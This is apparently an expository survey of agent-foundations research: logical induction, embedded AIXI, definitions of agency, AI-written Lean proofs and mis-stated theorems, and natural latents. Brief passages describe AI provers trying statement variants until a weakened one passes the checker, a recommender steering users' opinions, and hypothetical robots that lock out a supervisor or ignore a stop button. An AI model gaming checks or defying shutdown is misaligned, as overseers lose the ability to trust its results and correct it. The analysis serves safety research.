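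If an agent is slightly uncertain about which action it will take, the probabilities conditional on each action are well defined, but they can still be a poor guide to choosing. Suppose an agent always takes the left path, which pays 5, unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, in which case it goes right and falls off a cliff. The expected payoff given "right" is then terrible, even if the right path would pay 10 to an undamaged agent. The probabilities are correct, but an agent that goes left because of them makes a mistake.

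Designers could also force the agent to take each action at random occasionally, so that it learns from experience what each one leads to. The agent must not be able to predict when this will happen, or it could treat the random trials as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. This works in many settings, but Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which someone applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. Random trials would make stealing look better than it is, because an unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, while an applicant with a settled policy of stealing would not be hired.

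Demski and Garrabrant argue that people do something when they compare actions they won't take, and that nobody can yet write down what it is. Their argument responds to the possible objection that the five-and-ten problem is an artefact of one badly designed program, since people take the ten without difficulty. They agree that people manage, and they aren't predicting that intelligent machines will get stuck in this way. They also concede that there may be no objectively correct counterfactuals. The answer is easy from outside the problem because we can imagine putting a different agent into the same world, but doing so already separates the agent from its world, which is the step that needs a definition.

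### Logical induction

The five-and-ten agent errs partly because it proves things about its own behaviour. A limited reasoner often can't tell what a program will output, even when it has the source code. A theory of this uncertainty might give an agent usable probabilities for its own possible actions.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

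Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this demand with a weaker one based on a market. The definition has four parts:

- **Prices.** Each day the market gives every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.
- **Proofs.** A separate process slowly publishes a growing list of proved sentences.
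- **Traders.** A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day in response to the prices so far. An efficient trader's computing time on day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n.
- **Exploitation.** Each day, one values the trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that the published proofs still allow. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but can rise without limit.

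A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents every day once the proof has appeared, so this market fails. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. Suppose neither φ nor ψ is provable, but "φ or ψ" is. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total. Once the proof of "φ or ψ" appears, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining case.

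Self-reference could make such a market impossible. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and traders should buy. Otherwise χ is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at another must make no trade at some price in between, and the market can settle there. The resulting algorithm combines more and more traders each day, finds stable prices for the combination, and provably meets the criterion.

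#### What follows from the criterion

Most of the proofs have the same form: if a market lacked the property, an efficient trader could exploit it. Suppose the price of some sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time, so the price must converge. (The full proof also makes the trader's orders continuous and limits its risk.)

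Garrabrant and colleagues group the proved properties into twelve categories:

- **Coherence:** prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability.
- **Timely learning:** if a program can quickly write out a sequence of provable sentences, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 1, even if its proof appears much later.
- **Calibration:** probabilities match how often sentences turn out true, and with good feedback they are unbiased.
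- **Statistical patterns:** if the digits of π are really hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10%.
- **Logical relationships:** for example, the market learns to make the prices of mutually exclusive sentences add up to at most 1.
- **Open-mindedness:** if the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price doesn't approach 0 or 1.
- **Conditioning:** adding a new axiom by conditional probability gives another logical inductor.
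- **Expectations:** quantities that are hard to compute have well-behaved expected values.
- **Consistency:** the market learns to trust that its own axioms are consistent.
- **Halting:** it learns which recognizable families of programs halt, and learns not to expect the others to halt soon.
- **Introspection:** its probabilities for statements about its own current prices become accurate.
- **Self-trust:** it gives its future probabilities more credence than its current ones.

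Timely learning is the most striking of these properties. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on any one input proves it for that input. The market learns to give each case a high probability long before anyone could finish the run.

#### Why this supports the definition

Before stating their criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had wanted from good reasoning about logic, some since 1950 or earlier. They designed the criterion to secure only two, that the method is computable and that nobody can exploit it in practice. They then proved that ten others follow from the criterion.

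A short condition that implies ten properties other people had asked for separately is much less likely to have been tailored to fit them than a definition that lists them. If Garrabrant and colleagues had written all twelve properties into the definition, proving that it has them would have been no evidence in its favour. They compare this with probability theory, which gets similar support from the many good consequences of one rule against accepting bets that are certain to lose.

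The ten theorems all depend on the same idea of exploitation, so they aren't independent evidence for the definition. Someone who doubts that good reasoning means resisting gamblers could accept every theorem and still look for a different definition. Ville's definition of randomness, which is also based on gamblers, is open to a similar doubt.

One desired property is known to fail. Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's confidence in a true general law should approach certainty as it sees more and more instances of the law, and eventually all of them. Any computable method must lack either this property or coherence in the limit, so this failure is much less damaging than the one Ville found in von Mises's definition.

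The definition is also less unique than Turing's, because the markets that qualify can depend on which class of traders is allowed, whereas different models of computation give the same computable functions. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for mathematical convenience, and allowing only faster traders gives a weaker kind of inductor.

#### What it leaves open

Logical induction's guarantees concern the long run, and nobody can compute in general how long that is. Changing the prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion, because a trader can gain only a finite amount on those days. A market could therefore price "1 + 1 = 2" at one cent for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so the criterion is inadequate as a definition of good reasoning within any fixed period. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm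 impractical and compare it to an idealized theory of prediction that has inspired useful methods.

A logical inductor also has no method for selecting which questions to work on or which actions to take. If someone needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture, they can't direct its computation toward that problem.

The five-and-ten problem also remains. In 1993 a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, logic alone implies that anything would follow. A logical inductor may have reasonable conditional probabilities before a sentence is refuted, but no theorem guarantees this. Suppose market prices already reflect that an agent will take the five. The price of "A = 10" might be 0.000001 and that of "A = 10 and U = 10" might be 0.0000001. The probability of getting 10 given that the agent takes the ten is then only 0.1. A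 trader can earn less than a millionth of a dollar per share by correcting this mistake. The logical induction criterion pushes both prices towards 0 but doesn't fix the ratio between them, which the agent needs to compare its actions.

### Putting AIXI inside its world

Other researchers start with an agent that does act and try to embed it in its environment. The simplest way to embed AIXI is to use one probability distribution for the whole history, so that the same program can explain both the agent's actions and its percepts (its observations and rewards). In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this version joint AIXI and note that researchers had usually assumed it would fail but hadn't proved it.

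Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI on a world that returns the agent's last action as its next percept, a pattern a person would see at once. They adapt an earlier theorem to show that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never fully learns this pattern. The probability this predictor gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts falls to 0, whereas the probability given by ordinary AIXI's predictor stays above a fixed positive number.

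This result is weaker than it sounds, because no program can generate the troublesome sequence of actions. The proof treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, and joint AIXI's own policy might never produce such a sequence.

The failure also depends on whether the definition rescales probabilities. In the distribution that joint AIXI uses, the probabilities of the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If they are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. An informal claim that "the obvious embedding of AIXI fails" would probably omit the rescaling, even though it determines whether the claim is true in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

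Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older approach that uses reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. A version of AIXI with access to such an oracle belongs to the class of things it can reason about. But this agent still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

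*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proposes a related definition for worlds with several agents. It merges agent and environment into one probability measure, called a universe. The agent's part of the universe is the probability of the next action given the history, and the environment's part is the probability of the next percept given the history and that action. This lets the agent have beliefs about its own behaviour. However, the history still consists of separate actions and percepts, so the definition keeps the clear input and output channels that Emmy lacks. If the universe gives an action probability 0, the usual formula for the probability of its consequences is again 0/0.

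### What counts as an agent?

These models assume that we already know which part of the world is the agent. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair lists the definition of "agent" as an open problem. He suggests that an agent has something like a world model and a boundary, and does something like maximizing utility, then asks what exactly that means.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal definition: a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in the effects of its actions. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of an icy row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, then moves that way with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with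 probability 0.3. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it starts choosing left, which is evidence that it is an agent.

The same experiments can reveal a goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, which shows that position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram of decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that the agents choose optimally. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents of a kind defined in advance, but not that all agents are of that kind.

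An alternative starts from optimization. Kenton and colleagues quote Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimizing system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". A thermostat set to 20°C on a cold day shows how much the two ideas differ.

| System | Causal definition | Optimization definition |
|---|---|---|
| Room with no thermostat | No agent | Optimizing system that settles at the outdoor temperature |
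| Room with a thermostat and a working heater | No agent | Optimizing system that settles near 20°C |
| The same room after someone rewires the heater to cool | No agent | Optimizing system that settles at the lowest temperature the device can reach |
| Room with a thermostat that tests its heater and reverses its rule if necessary | Agent | Optimizing system that settles near 20°C with either wiring |

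Read literally, the optimization definition is too broad because it covers anything with a stable resting point. Altair's test cases include a ball rolling down a hill, which also ends up in a small set of places. Flint suggests a further property, redirectability. Turning the thermostat's dial to 18 redirects the whole room to 18, which seems to single out the thermostat. But Kenton and colleagues object that changing almost any variable changes the outcome. Replacing the windows, for example, would change the temperature at which a room with no thermostat settles. The definition identifies a system that reaches a target without identifying which part of it is the agent.

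Under the causal definition, an ordinary thermostat isn't an agent, because it keeps following the same rule after the heater has been rewired. But if its designers had known about the wiring, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

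The answer also depends on how one describes the system. If one treats the self-testing thermostat's experiments as part of a single, more complicated rule that never changes, then the thermostat doesn't adapt either. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their procedure also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail, such as merging a person and a robot with the same goal into one agent.

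Still, applying the definition has already exposed an error in a safety argument. An earlier paper considered a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of its user, instead of actual clicks. It concluded from a diagram that the system had no incentive to change people's opinions. But designers commonly train such a model on past clicks. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then change the model and so the system's policy, which means that by the causal test the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. The correction is good evidence that the definition is useful, even for readers who don't accept its answer about thermostats.

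More recent proposals haven't brought the definitions closer together. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent as a subsystem that maintains itself and has an interface through which it can change what happens outside. As stated here, the definition doesn't mention goals. A thermostat seems to qualify, since it stays intact and its signals affect the room's later temperature. The definition is hard to assess separately because it is part of a larger, unusual framework.

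*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) takes a much narrower view, with current AI products in mind. Its definition has four components, including goals, memory and a "policy generator", which is meant to distinguish an agent from a process that runs a fixed program. The definition would presumably exclude an ordinary thermostat, but it includes an assistant that remembers past conversations, pursues a user's objectives and adjusts to feedback. The paper calls this a conceptual decomposition, not a formal model. It deliberately leaves open what type of mathematical object a policy generator is and what it means for a goal to be satisfied. Somebody would have to settle both questions before proving a theorem about agents in this sense.

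## AI-written formal proofs and errors in their statements

AI systems can increasingly find proofs once someone has settled the definitions. On 20 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. The conjecture is that if a map given by polynomials has as many outputs as inputs, and its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can reverse it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes near each point.

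Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A reader can check the three points by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the whole counterexample in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in a document dated the next day. They also extended it to every higher dimension, but made no claim about dimension two.

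At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on ten long-standing problems from a model the company had not yet released. The model generated the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean version of each argument. The software developer Willison (2026) remarked that there was no information on how many other problems the model had tried without success.

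According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and in October released 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 families of related results. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of those without Lean proofs could contain mistakes, and nobody had independently verified the claims when Free Press Journal reported the release.

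The acceleration of mathematics as a whole is harder to measure. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, concluded in its August 2026 note *How much has discovery accelerated?* that mathematical discovery has accelerated "somewhat". AI helped solve three problems from five well-known lists in 2026, which METR calls weak evidence.

Mathematicians had agreed on the statement of the Jacobian conjecture long before any AI system worked on it. When a model writes both the Lean statement and the proof, a successful check shows only that the proof proves that statement, not that the statement expresses the intended claim.

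### Wrong statements that Lean accepts

Yanahama and Sannai (2026), in *Lean Atlas*, give a small example of a bad translation. An AI system asked to formalize "3/2 = 1.5" omits what kind of numbers these are. Lean takes them to be natural numbers, for which division rounds down, and the result is a provable statement that 3/2 = 1.

The same mistake could appear to solve a famous problem. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n equals 1/a + 1/b + 1/c for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. If division rounds down, 4/n and 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 are both 0 whenever n is above 4, so the equation holds. The cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean would accept a proof a few lines long, but the proof would have no bearing on the conjecture, which uses exact division.

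Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2025 report by Boris Alexeev, who found many faulty statements while formalizing Erdős problems in Lean. In some, the formalizer had mixed up variables or boundary cases. Others lacked an assumption that the original left implicit, or reformulated the question so freely that it became a different problem. A prover can prove or disprove any of these faulty statements without answering the question Erdős asked.

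A missing assumption often makes a statement false, and Lean is a great help in those cases. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes using AI agents to formalize a probability textbook. One theorem splits an integral over [a, b] into integrals over [a, c] and [c, b]. It assumes that both smaller integrals exist and concludes that the larger one does too. An AI agent flagged the theorem and produced a counterexample. A standing assumption elsewhere in the book rules out the counterexample, but the theorem omits that assumption.

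An extra assumption has the opposite effect, making the theorem weaker and easier to prove. The textbook's strong law of large numbers assumes that the random variables are mutually independent, while Mathlib's version only needs every pair to be independent. For example, if you toss two fair coins and a third variable records whether they match, any two of the three variables are independent, but together they determine the third. Shum wanted the textbook's version and correctly derived it from Mathlib's. Lean would also have accepted this weaker theorem if he had wanted the stronger one.

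Lean's proof checking guards against errors that make a statement false, but not against errors that make it too easy to prove. This probably matters more with AI provers than with people. A system that tries many versions of a statement until Lean accepts a proof of one is more likely to end up with a version that is too weak than one that is too strong.

A definition can also cover the wrong cases. Shum's project first defined the variance of a discrete random variable through Mathlib's integral, without requiring that the integral exist. Lean functions must return a value, so Mathlib's integral returns 0 when the integral doesn't exist. For example, a variable that takes each positive integer i with probability proportional to 1/i³ has a finite mean but infinite variance. The first definition would give it a variance of 0, the same as a constant. Shum fixed the definition by requiring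 proof that the integral exists.

Two further errors concern the hypotheses, and a paper on AI coding agents has examples of both. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) used Lean to check theorems about agents that repeatedly revise their own work. They prove that if quality has a fixed ceiling, the gains from successive rounds must shrink to zero, and that if every round gains at least some fixed amount, quality grows without limit. But they measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent that gained 0.01 in every round would pass 1 by round 101, so no agent can meet the second condition. As printed, the result about unlimited growth therefore covers no cases. It needs a scale without a maximum, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that an open-ended objective would have no maximum.

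The other error is to assume the hard part of what is to be proved. In another result by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, the agent's trained network stays fixed while the agent rewrites the software around it. The conclusion is that quality levels off at or below a ceiling that depends on the network. But one assumption is that the agent can't exceed that ceiling with any software it could build, which is already most of the conclusion. The researchers openly call this an assumption and warn that Lean can't check it. A reader who heard only of "a machine-checked proof that frozen models hit a ceiling" wouldn't know that the ceiling was largely assumed.

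### How often translations go wrong

People make these mistakes too. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for two sets of formal problems used to test AI provers. Reviewers found 118 mistakes among the 371 human-written formalizations in ProofNet, an error rate of 31.8%. In PutnamBench they have found at least 58 among 672, or 8.6%. Both sets consist largely of standard mathematics, where the problems' meanings are not disputed.

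Min and colleagues report that the best AI method correctly formalized 71.4% of theorem statements in a test on Euclidean geometry. This figure dates from April 2026 at the latest, before the summer's results, so newer models may do better. Humans had already formalized the definitions that the statements used, so the test did not cover formalizing definitions, the step that matters most for agent foundations. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2022 analysis of 150 failed translations in which mismatched definitions were the most common fault, and Mathlib has no ready-made definition of corrigibility.

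Researchers have also tried to automate the checking. One method tests whether Lean can derive a new formal statement from a trusted one and vice versa. The derivations have to be severely restricted, because any two proven theorems imply each other. Without restrictions, 1 + 1 = 2 would count as a correct translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. For a restricted checker called BEq+, 98.0% of the pairs it accepts are equivalent, but it accepts only 48.3% of all equivalent pairs. It can still accept n × 1 = n as equivalent to n + 0 = n, because both are so easy to prove.

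Even human judges can disagree about whether two statements are the same. The integral of 2x³ ln(x² + 1) from 0 to 1 is exactly 1/4, so "1/4 is positive" is equivalent to "this integral is positive", but most readers would reject it as a translation. Min and colleagues conclude that the designer of any checker must choose how much calculation to allow.

Many evaluations use a language model as the judge instead, often by having it translate the Lean statement back into English and compare the result with the original. Min and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee correctness. None of the figures above measures how often such a judge misses a wrong statement. BEq+ also needs a trusted formal statement for comparison, which nobody has for a new concept.

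### How Lean Compass shortens the reading list

If a person has to check the statement, it helps to know which parts of a large project can affect it. Yanahama and Sannai built Lean Compass to identify those parts. It uses the fact that every Lean declaration has a type and a value. A theorem's type is its statement, and its value is its proof. A definition's type specifies what kind of object it introduces, and its value is the content of the definition.

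Lean Compass works as follows:

1. It starts from a theorem that the user selects.
2. It adds every declaration that the theorem's statement mentions, and ignores those that appear only in the proof.
3. For each definition it reaches, it adds everything mentioned in the definition's type or its value.
4. It repeats this until nothing new turns up, then adds any axioms the project declares.

The invented theorem `never_harmful` is about a robot that can set a building on fire. Its statement mentions `State` and `Harmful`, so Lean Compass would list those two with the theorem. If the proof had used 200 lemmas, the tool would omit them all. The reviewer would open `Harmful` and see that it is false for every state.

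Dropping the lemmas is safe because the kernel has already checked the proof, and a lemma used only in the proof can't change what the theorem claims. Shum wants reviewers to read helper lemmas because AI agents sometimes move the main difficulty into a lemma's assumptions. But anyone who uses such a lemma has to prove the assumption, repeat it in the theorem's statement, or declare it as an axiom. Lean Compass keeps the statement and the axioms, so reviewers would see the assumption in the last two cases. Reading the lemmas is still useful for Shum's other goal, which is for the formal proof to follow the textbook's route.

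Yanahama and Sannai tested the tool on selected theorems from six projects.

| Project | Example theorem | Declarations before | Declarations after | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | A version of the theorem itself | 309 | 1 | Over 99% |
| Carleson's theorem | The classical theorem | 1,963 | 5 | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | The main theorem | 227 | 14 | 94.4% |
| PhysLib (physics) | Wick's theorem | 196 | 94 | 69.0% |
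| Fermat's Last Theorem | A milestone named after Mazur and Frey | 23 | 16 | 59.8% |
| XMSS (digital signatures) | A result on combining random oracles | 9 | 8 | 27.3% |

For the prime number theorem, a reviewer needs to read only one declaration, because the statement uses only standard terms from Mathlib, which the tool treats as trusted. The signature project defines most of its own terms, and a reviewer has to read nearly all of them. A formalization of POWER or of shutdown instructability would probably be more like the signature project. These figures count declarations rather than reading time, and one dense definition can take longer to understand than many routine lemmas.

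Trusting Mathlib also has a drawback, because the reviewer has to know how the library behaves. For the robot that locks its supervisor out of the control room, Lean Compass would list the defiance rate r/p but not Mathlib's convention about dividing by zero. The list would also not show the rounding in 3/2 or the missing integral in the variance.

### Machine-checked results near agent foundations

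The theorems about power and shutdown in the earlier sections have ordinary written proofs. Machine-checked work in and around the field includes the 2026 proofs about natural latents, the results on self-revising agents, a study of neural networks and a classic theorem of decision theory.

*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how people and AI systems now divide the work. The researchers asked how many attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input) a simple one-layer transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about nine and a half hours without further human input and derived the main theorems, which the researchers later had it formalize in Lean.

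One theorem covers functions of n bits that depend only on how many of them are 1. The number of heads needed equals the number of times the answer changes as that count rises from 0 to n. For a majority vote among three bits, the answers for counts 0 through 3 are no, no, yes, yes, so one head is enough. For the question "is the count odd?", the answer changes at every step, so the network needs n heads.

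Viswanathan and colleagues report that specifying the question precisely took considerable human effort, and they also reviewed the theorems. Their definition asks whether suitable weights exist in an arbitrarily wide network, so the theorem doesn't predict which weights training will find. Anyone interested in trained networks has to decide whether that is the right question, because the validity of the Lean proof doesn't depend on the answer.

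### The mechanized utility theorem

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem that economists and AI researchers most often cite when they model a rational agent as maximizing expected utility. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, presents a Lean proof of the theorem and claims to provide "a rigorous foundation" for applications that include AI alignment.

The theorem is about lotteries over finitely many outcomes. It assumes that an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, usually called axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which Thornley's theorems also use. The other two are:

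- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers p to q and q to r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence:** if it prefers p to q, it still does after someone mixes the same share of a third lottery into both.

The conclusion is that one can give each outcome a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Suppose the best prize is a car, with utility 1, and the worst is some cash, with utility 0. If the agent finds a holiday exactly as good as a 60% chance of the car and a 40% chance of the cash, the holiday's utility is 0.6.

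Li's printed version of continuity differs slightly from the usual one above. It requires the agent to prefer p to r, but q only has to be at least as good as r and no better than p. That allows q to be the same lottery as p, with the following result:

1. Suppose the agent prefers the car to the cash. Let p and q both be the car, and r the cash.
2. By continuity, there is a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, such that the agent prefers a gamble to the certain car. The gamble gives the car with probability α and the cash otherwise.
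3. Now apply independence. Start with the car and the cash, and mix the car into both with weight α. The car stays a certain car, and the cash becomes the gamble from step 2. The agent must therefore prefer the certain car to the gamble.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so the agent can't prefer the car to the cash.

The same argument works for any two lotteries, so the only agent that satisfies the printed axioms is indifferent between all lotteries. The theorem is true of that agent, with the same utility for every outcome, but an ordinary expected-utility maximizer who wants the car doesn't satisfy the axioms.

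Li also prints the Lean text of continuity and independence, and it has the same form. If the kernel checked that text, the theorem has almost no content, even though its proof may well be flawless. An easy fix is to apply continuity only when the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r. The mistake is awkward because the paper lists greater precision at decision boundaries among its contributions, and the problem arises exactly where q reaches the boundary.

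The command `#print axioms` would not reveal the error, because the four conditions are assumptions about the agent, not axioms of Lean. The statement would also pass a test for contradictory assumptions, since the indifferent agent meets all four conditions. A reviewer would have to ask for something more specific, such as an example of an agent that meets the conditions and prefers the car to the cash.

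The printed axioms become contradictory when combined with the assumption that a robot prefers running to being off. Anyone who built a safety argument on this combination could prove any claim. For example, Lean would accept a proof that the robot always obeys its stop button and also a proof that it never does.

With the axiom repaired, Lean would certify that if an agent's preferences meet the four conditions, expected utility represents them. That would be useful library code, but the claim about alignment needs much more support. Nobody has shown that trained AI systems have preferences of this kind, and designers may not want them to. Li calls completeness an idealization and notes that experiments have challenged independence, and Thornley's approach to the shutdown problem depends on giving up completeness. The theorem also allows any goal, so a robot that assigns utility 1 to a burning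 building and 0 to everything else is rational by these standards.

### Which errors tools can catch

Proof assistants are most useful for catching claims that are too strong. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had conjectured that picking the best answer from several agents could beat the highest quality any one of them can reach. Their work in Lean turned up a counterexample in which two agents reach different answers of equal value. Lean would also have rejected a step in Krakovna and Kramar's proof that requires one reward to be strictly greater than another, which fails when both are zero.

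Finding claims that are too weak requires other tests, and software can help with most of them. It can list the definitions a theorem depends on, search for an example that meets the hypotheses, or look for an absurd consequence. People still have to decide which examples ought to qualify and which consequences are absurd. They also have to repeat this work after changes. In Shum's project, an earlier review no longer counts if the Lean statement, the source passage or a relevant lemma changes.

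A proof can sometimes settle whether a definition is right, as the Jacobian counterexample shows. Ramos and colleagues defined derivatives in Isabelle by rules for rewriting formulas. The rules could have contained a mistake, so they proved that the rules always give the same result as the ordinary derivative from calculus. Disputing their definition would therefore mean disputing the ordinary one.

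That test was possible because mathematicians already agreed on a definition of the derivative, but there is no agreed definition of corrigibility or of being switched off. Even if an AI system translated Nayebi's flawed definition of a working off switch into Lean without changing its meaning, a machine that kept running after its supervisor told it to stop would still count as off.

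## Natural latents as a test of AI-written proofs

In 2026 language models wrote a long Lean proof about the definition of a natural latent, which John Wentworth and David Lorell propose as an account of the concepts that different minds can translate into each other. They had two versions of the definition, and the proof is about whether the stricter one can replace the looser one.

### Concepts that two minds can share

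Two models can make exactly the same predictions about the world but use different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when translation between such models is guaranteed. The models could belong to two people, or to a person and an AI system.

The natural latents setup has two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to everything they can observe in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains these observations with a latent variable, a quantity neither observes directly. The latent must account for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This condition is called mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

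She has that guarantee exactly when her latent also meets a second condition, redundancy, which means that anyone can work out the latent from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The proof is short in the exact case.

1. Suppose Alice can compute her latent from X₁ and also from X₂. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed values are independent too. But they are always equal, and a quantity is independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has a single possible value. Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's.
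2. Conversely, X₁ itself trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and so does X₂. Bob might use either as his latent. Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so her latent must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Two well-separated parts of the gas have the same temperature, and their detailed states are independent given that temperature.

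### Two versions of the definition

Suppose one kind of die has only the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and another has only 2, 4 and 6. Someone picks a die at random and rolls it twice. The kind of die is a natural latent because either roll reveals it and the rolls are independent given the kind.

If the latent also includes an unrelated coin toss, its possible values are "odd die, heads", "odd die, tails", "even die, heads" and "even die, tails". Neither roll shows how the coin landed, so this latent fails redundancy as stated above. But it meets a looser condition, because someone who has seen the first roll learns nothing more about the latent from the second. The looser condition defines a stochastic natural latent, and the stricter one defines a deterministic natural latent.

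In symbols, H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains for someone who knows B, and I(A;B|C) is the information that A and B share for someone who knows C. The errors of a latent Λ are:

- Mediation, in both versions: I(X₁;X₂|Λ)
- Stochastic redundancy: I(Λ;X₂|X₁) and I(Λ;X₁|X₂)
- Deterministic redundancy: H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂)

If a stochastic natural latent has no error, removing the noise leaves a deterministic one. Realistic latents have some error, which makes it much less clear what counts as noise.

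The usual example is a biased die. In *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, someone rolls it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, and either batch is enough to estimate the bias "to reasonable precision". The qualification is needed because 1,000 rolls determine the chance of a six only to within a percentage point or two, and no batch is enough to determine the later decimal places.

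The calculation is easier for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two batches of 1,000 tosses share about 3.9 bits of information. The approximate errors of four possible latents follow, in bits, with the two redundancy errors added together.

| Latent | Mediation | Stochastic redundancy | Deterministic redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 | 1.0 | Infinite |
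| Which eighth of the range the first batch's share of heads falls in | 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Whether heads or tails won the first batch | 2.9 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| A constant | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

The exact bias does best under the stochastic definition, with a total error of 1.0, but is useless under the deterministic one. Rounding the bias gives a deterministic latent with a total error of about 1.6. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists whose error is at most a modest multiple of the stochastic one's.

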